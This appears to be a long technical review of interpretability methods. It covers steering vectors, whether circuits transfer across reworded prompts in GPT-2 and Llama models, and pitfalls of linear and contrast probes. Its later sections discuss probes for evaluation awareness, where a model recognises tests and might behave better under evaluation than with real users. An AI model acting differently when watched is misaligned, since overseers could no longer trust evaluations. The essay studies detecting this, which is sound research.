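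If steerability is 3 when A marks the behaviour and −1 when B does, a balanced test set gives an average of 1, which hides the difference. Balancing the training data doesn't prevent this, because it removes a constant letter direction, not a difference in how the model responds to the vector. Correcting for the model's general preference for A wouldn't help either, because that changes the starting score, not the slope. Reporting steerability separately for each option token would reveal the difference.

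Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering works better when the activation differences in the training examples point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the same relationship. Before steering, a researcher could therefore compute one vector from the examples where A marks the behaviour and another from those where B does, then compare their directions. A large difference would be a reason to suspect that the letters affect the vectors, although similar directions wouldn't rule out a difference in how later layers respond.

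### Numbers in arithmetic

Numbers can't be interchangeable the way names are, because the answer to 226 − 68 depends on both numbers. The corresponding assumption for arithmetic is that the model applies the same procedure to any two numbers, as a person does when subtracting digit by digit. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) reports evidence against this assumption in four models, including Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B.

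At the level of whole attention heads and MLP layers, the operations seemed to share one mechanism. In Llama-3-8B, a few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and the later MLP layers produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operations. Nikankin and colleagues then found that about 200 neurons per MLP layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the performance.

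Many of these neurons respond to particular numerical patterns. One is active in subtraction when the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. Each neuron contributes a little, and the right answer gets the highest score because many neurons raise its score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one simple pattern, though they chose the types of pattern by looking at the neurons themselves.

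Setting all the neurons for one type of pattern to zero lowered accuracy on prompts that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy usually fell less on prompts that didn't fit it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen by the patterns that a given prompt fitted, brought accuracy close to zero. Removing the same number of important neurons chosen at random reduced accuracy much less. So which neurons produce the answer depends on the numbers in the prompt.

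Whether the operands' values matter therefore depends on how finely the researcher describes the mechanism. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for different versions of addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In three of five comparisons, each circuit worked on the other's prompts, and in the other two, only one of the circuits did. But they treated each MLP layer as a single component, so the comparison couldn't show whether two prompts used different neurons in the same layer.

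The four models also store numbers such as 226 as single tokens, which makes digit-by-digit subtraction difficult. A model that splits numbers into digits might use a more general procedure, and Nikankin and colleagues do not rule this out.

### Where a role-based account survives

A role and a token are hard to tell apart when they nearly always occur together. In most multiple-choice questions, B is the second option, so a model can learn to respond to the letter, the position or both without losing accuracy. Almost any name or food, however, can appear anywhere in a list. This may be why binding markers transfer well to new words, while the mechanism for answer letters depends partly on the letters.

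Li and Webb's experiments support this explanation, at least for models trained on a single task. With two patterns and a vocabulary of 100 tokens, changing the role in the activations switched the model's answer on only 5% of prompts. With 500 tokens or more, it switched the answer on nearly all prompts. Keeping the vocabulary at 100 but training on ten patterns raised the figure to 95%. Removing features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols made little difference, so the variety of the training data mattered more than the design of the network.

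Large models trained on ordinary text also have mechanisms based on roles. Li and Webb build on 2025 work by Yang and colleagues, who found attention heads that convert tokens into abstract roles and later heads that use those roles to continue a pattern. The existence of these heads doesn't show which tokens they handle equally well.

Whether a model uses the role or the token can also change during training. Li and Webb measured their models when accuracy first reached 95%. When they trained the models with small vocabularies well beyond that point, the intervention eventually began to work. This suggests that a role-based mechanism developed after the models could do the task. A test result from one version of a model may therefore not hold for a later version, even if both answer equally well.

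## Checking whether rewording the prompt changes the circuit

The tests so far replace words but keep the rest of the sentence the same. The published indirect-object circuit is also supposed to cover 15 wordings and two name orders. Variengien later wrote that he expected the circuits for other prompts to be variations of it. A researcher can test this by finding a separate circuit for each version of the sentence and running each circuit on the other versions.

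### Building the variants

A useful variant keeps the rule that determines the answer and changes one other thing. Rai and colleagues built these variants of the indirect-object task. The last column gives GPT-2 small's accuracy on each.

| What changes | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the names | the answer comes first (ABBA) or second (BABA) | 98.8% and 99.6% |
| Voice | "John was given a drink by" | 94.8% |
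| Extra text | "Mary was talking on the phone" comes between the two clauses | 68.4% |
| Number of people | Mary, John and Sam go to the store, and John and Mary give Sam a drink | 60.8% |
| Type of label | "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names | 99.8% |

Even careful variants tend to change more than one thing. In the passive version, the answer is the person who gives the drink rather than the person who receives it. The extra text makes the prompt longer and repeats Mary's name. "Person X" turns each name into two tokens, and the prompt has to end with "Person" instead of "to". If a circuit fails on one of these variants, any of its differences from the original prompt could be the reason.

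The test itself has five steps:

1. Write several hundred prompts for each variant, using the same names, places and objects, and set some aside for testing. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 to test it.
2. Check that the model can still do the task on each variant.
3. Find one circuit per variant, with the same search method and the same number of connections each time.
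4. Run every circuit on the test prompts of every variant.
5. For each variant, compare the circuits from the other variants with the variant's own circuit.

The last step uses this difference, for a circuit found on variant A and tested on variant B:

shortfall = faithfulness of B's circuit on B − faithfulness of A's circuit on B

Comparing A's circuit's score on B with its score on A would be less informative, because B may be harder to explain. If B's own circuit scores only 0.6 on B, we can't expect A's circuit to score higher. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than the variation they would expect from the choice of test prompts alone.

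If both circuits in a pair of variants transfer, the test gives no evidence that the rewording matters. If neither transfers, the model may use different mechanisms for the two variants. If only one transfers, the result is harder to interpret, because that circuit may include everything the other variant needs plus something more, or the two mechanisms may be different but share some parts.

### Comparing edges, faithfulness and signals

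A transfer test compares circuits by faithfulness. Researchers also compare circuits by the connections they contain or the information those connections carry, and the three comparisons can give different results.

Edge overlap is the easiest to compute, but it is hard to interpret without reference points. Rai and colleagues kept 5% of a model's connections in each circuit. Two random circuits of that size have an overlap of 0.026, and two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant have an overlap of 0.58. An overlap of 0.45 between two variants is therefore much closer to the same-variant value than to chance. Edge overlap can also miss a real change, because many automated methods give each connection one score for the whole prompt. A head that acts at "Mary" in one variant and at "John" in another then counts as the same.

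Faithfulness can also fail to detect a change, because a transfer test carries over only the list of connections. The model recomputes the activations on the new prompt, so the circuit can pass even if the same connections carry quite different information.

A made-up name mover head shows how this can happen. At the end of the prompt, the head receives a query from an earlier head and copies the name whose key has the largest dot product with that query. The first number in each key is 1 if the name comes after "and", and the second is 1 if the person is the main topic of the sentence.

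| Prompt | Query | Key of the right name | Key of the wrong name | Match with the right name | Match with the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABA | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| ABBA | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |

The same two heads and the same connection produce the answer in both orders, so edge overlap is 100% and each circuit transfers perfectly to the other order. But the model selects the name after "and" in one order and the main topic in the other. Moving the BABA query into the ABBA prompt would therefore make the head copy the wrong name.

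In this way, two prompts can use the same heads but different mechanisms. The name mover still copies the best match, but the earlier head specifies the name to copy differently. Detecting this change requires comparing the signals or patching a signal from one variant into the other.

### Name order in GPT-2 small

The example simplifies what several studies have found in GPT-2 small. The studies began with the open question of what "position" means in the S-inhibition signal. The original guess was the distance between the two occurrences of "John", but Variengien thought the evidence for this was weak.

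*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes instead that the signal depends only on whether the repeated name comes before or after the word "and". The researchers tested this at the second "John" by replacing the outputs of the attention layers that contain the induction heads (layers 5 and 6) with outputs from other prompts. Those prompts had random names and shared almost nothing with the originals except whether the repeated name came before or after "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero.

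That result would also fit a more general signal for where a name is in the text. To test this, the researchers changed only "and" to "alongside", which keeps the names in the same order. The signals from these prompts didn't work as replacements, which rules out a general position signal and shows that the wording between the names matters. The original study couldn't have detected this because all its templates joined the names with "and". But testing one substitute word doesn't establish that "and" is special, since other common ways of joining two names might also work.

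Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, compared the two name orders directly. They used sparse autoencoders to trace how GPT-2 small completes one prompt in each order. The same groups of heads appeared in both circuits and matched the published ones, but the features that passed between them were completely different. With "John and Mary" (BABA), the model finds the answer roughly as follows:

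1. At "Mary", a feature marks a person or thing that comes right after "and".
2. At the second "John", an induction feature predicts "and", because "and" followed the first "John".
3. At the end of the prompt, this information makes the model look for whatever came after "and", and a name mover copies "Mary".

This can't work with "Mary and John" (ABBA), because the name after "and" is the wrong answer. Instead, "Mary" activates a feature for the main topic of the text. The repeated "John" suppresses the search for a name after "and", and the model retrieves the main topic. Ge and colleagues call their illustration of these differences non-rigorous, and two prompts are too few to establish how general the differences are.

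Franco and colleagues have since tested the same idea on a larger scale. They crossed 15 wordings with the two name orders and traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. Their method, ACC++, needs only one run of the model per prompt and no patching. It starts from the heads that directly affect the answer. For each head, it identifies which contributions from earlier components made the head attend to a given word, then removes the most important ones until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals, and ACC++ repeats the process for the components that sent them.

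In this method, a signal is the part of a component's output that lies along one of the directions the receiving head uses to match words. When Franco and colleagues compared two circuits, they counted a connection as shared only if its signal lay along the same direction in both. Two circuits that connect the same components could therefore have an overlap of zero.

GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, with no clear sub-groups for wording in either. By this measure, the assumption that wording is irrelevant held for this model and these 15 templates, but the assumption that name order is irrelevant failed.

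The two groups shared many signals. The clearest difference was at head 9.9, one of the main name movers. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads add a signal at "Kelly" that the researchers' automated method labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at "to", and the match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, Justin, and the signals have vaguer labels, such as a token that completes a structure or sequence.

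The labels deserve some caution because a language model wrote them, and Franco and colleagues describe them as suggestive. In a random sample of prompts, 63% of GPT-2 small's signals had a label that matched the signal's strongest examples better than it matched random text. The two example prompts differ in wording as well as name order, but the wording is unlikely to explain much because the prompts did not group by wording.

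Still, these studies used three different methods and all found that the model treats the name after "and" specially, and their agreement is better evidence than any single label.

### One variable or two mechanisms?

It is less clear that the two name orders use different mechanisms rather than different values of one variable. Franco and colleagues compared the signals that head 9.9 receives in the two orders and found a negative similarity, on a scale from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). But a model with a single variable for the side of "and" could also produce a negative similarity if it stored "before" as a negative number along some direction and "after" as a positive one.

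Wang and colleagues' swaps of the S-inhibition signal give this simpler account some support. When they replaced the signal with one from the opposite name order, the model switched to the other name. The later heads can therefore use the signal from either order, as a shared variable would allow. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* also describes the signal as one property with two values.

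The single variable doesn't explain everything, though. In Ge and colleagues' account, the model finds the answer in ABBA prompts through a feature for the main topic, which isn't just the opposite of coming after "and". Franco and colleagues likewise found generic cues in the ABBA circuit rather than the "first item in a pair" signal one might expect.

Removing the "second item" signal from prompts in both orders would help settle the question. If only the BABA mechanism relies on it, the ABBA answers should barely change. If both orders depend on the same before-or-after variable, the ABBA answers should get worse too, because the model would lose the information about which name to avoid.

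The name movers copy whichever name the earlier heads select, regardless of name order, so the order matters only for claims about how the earlier heads select that name.

### Wording in other models and tasks

Rewording the prompt didn't change the circuit in GPT-2 small, but this doesn't hold for every model. When Franco and colleagues traced the same task in Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size, the circuits formed many small groups that matched the wording. A researcher who found no effect from the 15 wordings in GPT-2 small would have been wrong to pool them in Pythia-160M.

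Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a sharper split in subject-verb agreement. Given the start of a sentence such as "The book on the table", the model should prefer a singular verb to a plural one. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version. They found a circuit for each prompt with CEAP, their refinement of EAP-IG. CEAP also gives more stable circuits when a researcher draws new prompts from the same template.

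In GPT-2 small, the patterns fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. The circuits were large enough to reproduce the model's behaviour fairly well, with an average faithfulness error below 0.2.

This is strong evidence that one circuit doesn't cover all the patterns, but the patterns differ in more than wording. In "The teachers the parent", the verb agrees with the noun right before it. In "The book from the tables", it agrees with an earlier noun, so the model has to ignore the nearer one. A model could reasonably use a different circuit for each case. If the two groups divide this way, the result is about two kinds of agreement, not rewording in the ordinary sense. Grouping the circuits by which noun controls the verb, and then by wording within each group, would separate the two explanations.

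Wu and colleagues also ran a transfer test on two single prompts, one beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" and the other "The teachers the parent". The two circuits had 712 and 754 connections, and their overlap was only 0.13. The score in this test is the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
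|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to ..." | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The score of −0.224 may come from the corrupted prompt rather than from the circuit, which Wu and colleagues describe as pushing the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. In this test, everything outside the circuit keeps its activations from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which itself calls for the wrong verb form. A circuit that did nothing would therefore leave the score at the corrupted prompt's level, which should be negative. Without the corrupted prompt's score for comparison, we can't tell whether the borrowed circuit made things worse or just failed to help.

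In the first row of the table, the circuit from "The teachers the parent" shares few edges with the other prompt's own circuit, yet it kept most of the preference for the correct answer on that prompt. Low edge overlap therefore doesn't show that a circuit will fail on a reworded prompt.

A circuit found using some templates may not describe others, and there is no general rule yet for predicting which templates share a circuit. Wu and colleagues conclude more broadly that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can word a task in endless ways. The evidence doesn't support this broader conclusion, since endless wordings could still use a small number of circuits, just as the 15 agreement patterns fell into two groups.

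In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, and these models solve tasks with smaller circuits. Such a model has few connections to spare, so it might have to use the same ones for every wording. Wu and colleagues tested this on two Python tasks: closing a string with the right type of quotation mark, and predicting what follows "else" or "elif". Their circuits contained about 5.2% of the connections.

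| Model | Overlap between templates, quotation marks | Overlap between templates, "else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 0.9 million non-zero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Two dense models | 0.37 and 0.38 | 0.39 and 0.42 |

The overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but it was barely higher than in the dense models, and for quotation marks it was lower. Circuits for the two different tasks also overlapped more, so the rise may have come from unrelated circuits having to share parts rather than from the model merging its circuits for one task. Sparsity therefore didn't solve the problem. Overlaps of 0.3 to 0.45 are still more than ten times what two random circuits of this size would have, so the templates did share a good part of their circuits in both kinds of model.

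### How often circuits transfer

Rai and colleagues ran the broadest transfer test, comparing 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models: GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
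| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Less than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. That fraction is a poor estimate of how often rewording matters, because 101 of the 136 pairs come from the box task, and most of those vary the number of boxes or the position of the box in question. Only about 15 pairs are rewordings in the usual sense, with changes to the name order, the voice, the punctuation or the phrasing of a sum.

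The test for failure is also strict, because a shortfall larger than the expected variation counts even if it is small. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the eighth object scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, where the fourth object's own circuit scored 0.98. Rai and colleagues count this as a failure, and it contributes to one of their seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers, though most researchers would be happy with a circuit that scored 0.92. The failure in the other direction is more serious: the fourth object's circuit scored 0.63 on questions about the eighth, where the eighth object's own circuit scored 0.93. Researchers who use this kind of test should report the sizes of the shortfalls as well as the number of failures.

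In Rai and colleagues' full results for Qwen, the first object's circuit scores 0.80 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, a drop of 0.53. Their main text highlights a drop from 0.93 to 0.27, but 0.93 is the score of the eighth object's circuit on questions about the eighth object. The shortfall of 0.66 is still correct as a comparison of the two circuits on the same questions.

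In the full results, the first object's circuit scores at least 0.68 on questions about each of the first seven objects, but only 0.27 on questions about the last one. All three pairs in the box task in which neither circuit transferred also involve the last position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely on different mechanisms at the ends of a list than in the middle, which may partly explain the drop. It can't fully explain it, because the first object is at an end too.

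#### Names and "Person X"

Replacing the names with "Person X" and "Person Y" was the only change that made both circuits fail in all three models. Each cell gives the score of the borrowed circuit, then the score of the variant's own circuit.

| Model | Name circuit on "Person X" prompts | "Person X" circuit on name prompts | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.56 (own: 0.83) | 0.60 (own: 0.73) | 0.30 |
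| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.78 (own: 0.92) | 0.79 (own: 0.90) | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.76 (own: 0.84) | 0.66 (own: 0.93) | 0.39 |

All three models get at least 99% of the answers right on both variants, so the difference between the circuits doesn't show up in accuracy. Circuits found on one variant still account for over half of the model's performance on the other, which suggests that the mechanisms overlap.

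This is good evidence that the name circuit isn't a circuit for people in general, but the labels may not have caused the change. "Person" appears before every letter and again at the end of the prompt. A model can narrow down the answer by looking up what followed "Person" earlier, which it can't do when the prompt ends in "to". Testing a prompt that uses "X" and "Y" alone and ends in "to" would show whether letters are enough to change the circuit.

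#### The search method can change the result

Rai and colleagues repeated some of their EAP-IG tests on GPT-2 small with a slower method that patches each connection directly. Each cell again shows the borrowed circuit's score, followed by the score of the variant's own circuit.

| Circuit found on, then tested on | EAP-IG | Direct patching |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA, then BABA | 0.52 (own: 0.85) | 0.54 (own: 0.94) |
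| BABA, then ABBA | 0.55 (own: 0.59) | 0.93 (own: 0.87) |
| Ordinary prompts, then prompts with extra text | 0.61 (own: 0.56) | 0.95 (own: 0.92) |
| Prompts with extra text, then ordinary prompts | 0.55 (own: 0.73) | 0.94 (own: 0.94) |

The methods give consistent results on name order. The BABA circuit works on ABBA prompts, but the ABBA circuit does much worse on BABA prompts. This fits the account by Franco and colleagues if the BABA circuit contains both the "second item" signal and the generic cues that ABBA prompts rely on, but nobody has checked whether it does. The "Person X" failures also appeared with direct patching.

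For the extra text, transfer works in only one direction with EAP-IG but in both with direct patching, so the one-way result probably reflects a poor circuit rather than a second mechanism. Other EAP-IG results also point to poor circuits. On prompts with extra text, the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.56, while the circuit found on BABA prompts scored 0.89, the highest of any. If a variant's own circuit is far from the best available, comparing against it can hide a real failure or produce a false one.

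#### Sequences, where everything transferred

In the sequence task, a list of names or other tokens repeats, and the model has to continue it when the last repetition breaks off. The variants changed how much of the sequence the model had to match. All nine pairs, three in each model, transferred in both directions. The assumption that this length is irrelevant held here, at least at the level of connections. The task wasn't reworded in any other way, so other changes might still affect the circuit.

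These results also show that edge overlap can fail to predict faithfulness. In Llama, the circuits for the three sequence variants had an average overlap of 0.50, and so did the circuits for ordinary, three-person and extra-text indirect-object prompts. But all the sequence pairs transferred both ways, and none of the indirect-object pairs did. Across all 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

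### When the circuit works but the explanation fails

Some rewordings don't change the circuit but show that the description of what it does is wrong. If an indirect-object prompt repeats "Mary" as well as "John", the three-step algorithm drops both names and has nothing left to output. In 2024, researchers tested the published circuit on prompts where the algorithm should fail, and it still worked.

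Another experiment, from August 2026, measured how much a second "Mary" weakens the model's preference for the right name. It used 128 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was similar to "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", and the other replaced the second "Mary" with a neutral word such as "Cedar". Repeating "Mary" lowered the logit difference between the two names by only 0.23 on average, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the right name fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. If the model suppressed every repeated name equally, the two names should have ended up with similar scores.

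The heads' attention patterns suggest why. The duplicate token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as they respond to a repeated subject, but the S-inhibition heads mostly continued to attend to the second "John". A better description of the second step might therefore be "drop the name of the person who is giving", since the model detects all the repetitions but mainly acts on one of them. The experiment included no patching, so this explanation is still a guess. The effect also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.84. If the drops are normally distributed, about one pair in ten lost more than 1.3.

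"Mary Park" is a mild test because the second "Mary" is part of a place name. Rai and colleagues' variant adds "Mary was talking on the phone", which repeats the answer as a person who does something. GPT-2 small's accuracy on this variant was only 68.4%, while Llama and Qwen made almost no errors. The repetition may not be the only cause, because the added text also makes the prompt longer and gives it another clause. Although GPT-2 small's behaviour changed a great deal, its ordinary circuit still described the model well on average on these prompts, with a faithfulness score of 0.95 by direct patching. The circuit might even account for the errors, but checking this would require counting how many of the model's wrong answers it reproduces, because an average can't show that.

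A model can also reuse components for a different task. In 2023, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a larger GPT-2 model reuses most of its indirect-object circuit to name the colour of an object in a list. This counts against the idea that every template needs its own circuit. But a head that copies whatever other heads select will be useful for many tasks, so finding it in two circuits is weak evidence that those other heads select in the same way in both.

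Franco and colleagues tested the effect of translating the prompt by running the indirect-object task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used many of the same components in all four languages. When the researchers also compared the signals passed between heads, the circuits grouped first by template structure and then, within each group, by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and distance in the language family tree. Four languages give only six pairs, so the exact figure means little, but the pattern was similar in Gemma-2 2B. The language of the prompt is therefore close to irrelevant here for finding which heads matter, but it does matter for reading or changing the signals between them.

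## Checking probes and directions built from contrasting prompts

Wording can affect a probe even more directly than a circuit, because researchers often define a probe's concept by writing two contrasting sets of prompts. Such a probe relies on the irrelevance assumption that any other prompts expressing the same contrast would give nearly the same result.

### Building a direction by subtraction

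A good example is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers want to detect it because a model that recognises a test could behave better during the test than it does with real users. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains "You are talking to a real user:" and the other contains "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At each layer, they recorded the activation at the last token and computed

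direction = average of (activation on the user prompt − activation on the evaluator prompt)

They then scaled the direction to length 1. A new prompt's score is the dot product of its activation with this direction, so a higher score means the prompt looks more like ordinary use. To check the direction, they scored real user requests and benchmark questions and computed the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the "keys" study (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models.

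Subtraction removes whatever the two prompts share and keeps every difference between them. For instance, only one of the two phrases mentions AI, and "evaluator" is a rarer word than "user". If the concept contributes a vector c to the difference and these incidental wording differences contribute w, the direction is c + w. Adding more pairs with the same two phrases won't remove w, because every pair contains it. Tan and colleagues could balance the letters A and B across their training examples, but a researcher who writes only one phrase for each side can't balance the wording this way. The wording is a hidden setting, because readers can't tell from the reported score which phrases produced it.

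### An early warning from "knowledge" probes

In 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find out what a model knows without telling the probe any right answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the activations, and normalise the "Yes" and "No" versions separately so that the answer word itself doesn't dominate.
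3. Train a probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true. The two probabilities for a question should add up to 1, and they shouldn't both be close to 0.5.

The training minimises this loss, averaged over the questions:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The idea was that few things in a model besides knowledge would be this consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. For example, a probe could give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse when the number is odd. Both terms of the loss would be zero for every question, although the probe's output depends only on whether the word count is even.

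The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, ending each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard methods for finding the main groups in data also separated the prompts by these words, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

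Nobody would add "Banana" to a real dataset, so the paper also tested more natural changes. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The probes may not have represented her opinion as such, because a probe that only checked whether two words in the prompt matched would give the same result. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

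The most worrying change for an ordinary experiment was an instruction to interpret each question literally. It made the probes in Chinchilla more accurate on a set of questions about common misconceptions, although the questions and answers stayed the same. The differences between prompts were less systematic in other models. A researcher could reasonably have written the prompt either way, and the method provides no way to tell which version measures knowledge.

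These methods fail partly because they have no labels. A probe trained on the correct answers worked well in all the experiments, since "Banana" and "Shed" did not help predict the labels. But labels protect against a nuisance property only if it varies independently of them. If every positive review had ended in "Banana", a labelled probe could also have learned to detect that word.

### Control tasks measure memorisation

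Labels create another problem, because a flexible probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this a probe can do. They started with a task that has 45 possible labels, identifying each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word type a random label and kept it in every sentence. If "dog" has label 7, every "dog" has label 7, whatever its role. The probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

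selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The more flexible probe gains 0.1 points on the real task but can memorise almost any labels, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity there was higher (31.4 points).

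Researchers still use this check. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, for example, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) computed selectivity for 12 concepts at 19 stages of training. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, however, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that giving each word a fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language, where "book" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe.

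Control tasks also can't detect a nuisance property that is correlated with the target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target. But a probe that reads only the nuisance property would also have high selectivity, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. Detecting this problem requires prompts that have one property but not the other.

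### Evaluation awareness or exam format?

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such prompts for evaluation awareness. Probes for it are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from real user requests, but benchmark questions also tend to have a rigid format, such as a question with four options. Devbunova crossed the two properties to get four groups of prompts, then trained two linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, while the decorrelated probe was trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

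| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Decorrelated probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | exam | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First turns of dialogues from a benchmark | test | free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | ordinary use | free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as exam questions | ordinary use | exam | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications match the format in every row. Length is an unlikely explanation, because Devbunova selected user requests that matched the benchmark questions in length. When another model rewrote the requests in formal, academic language without the exam format, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations, so the assumption that tone is irrelevant held for this probe. The assumption that format is irrelevant failed at every layer reported, where the probe classified between 94.3% and 94.6% of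 the requests rewritten in the exam format as evaluations.

The rewriting also introduced an artefact. At first, the rewriting model filled in answers to some of the requests, and the standard probe classified only 55–70% of them as evaluations. Removing the answers raised this to 94–95%. Leaving them in would have led to an underestimate of the effect of format.

It is less clear that the decorrelated probe detects evaluation context. It was trained on examples from all four groups and the standard probe on only two, so the 7.2% and 94.5% come from tests of unequal difficulty. The groups also come from different sources, so the probe could have learned to recognise the style of the rewriting model and of the dialogue dataset, which would separate the groups just as well. Testing it on evaluations and user requests from new sources would show whether it learned something more general.

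The intended labels are also debatable. A question with four lettered options is decent evidence of a test, so a model that could recognise tests might reasonably classify the rewritten requests as tests. The first line of a dialogue gives little indication of a test. The experiment shows that format drives the standard probe's output, but not which prompts the model should have classified as tests.

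### Thirty-six wrappers around the same task

When researchers use these probes to compare models, wording can change the conclusion as well as the score. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models and reported that larger ones have more evaluation awareness. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 and did not find this pattern. The best AUROC fell from 0.756 in the smallest Gemma 2 model to 0.586 in the largest, and in Qwen2.5 it rose and fell with no steady trend. Both studies subtracted average activations and scored the resulting directions on the same 400 prompts.

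Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much of such a result could come from wording alone. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, then paired each of the first six with each of the second, making 36 pairs. Each pair forms a wrapper, the contrasting wording placed around a fixed task text. The task text was identical byte for byte, so any difference between the directions had to come from the wrapper.

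Each model's score was its largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer. These are the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the wrappers, all with the same evaluation framing.

| Framing of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model behind a production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
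| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

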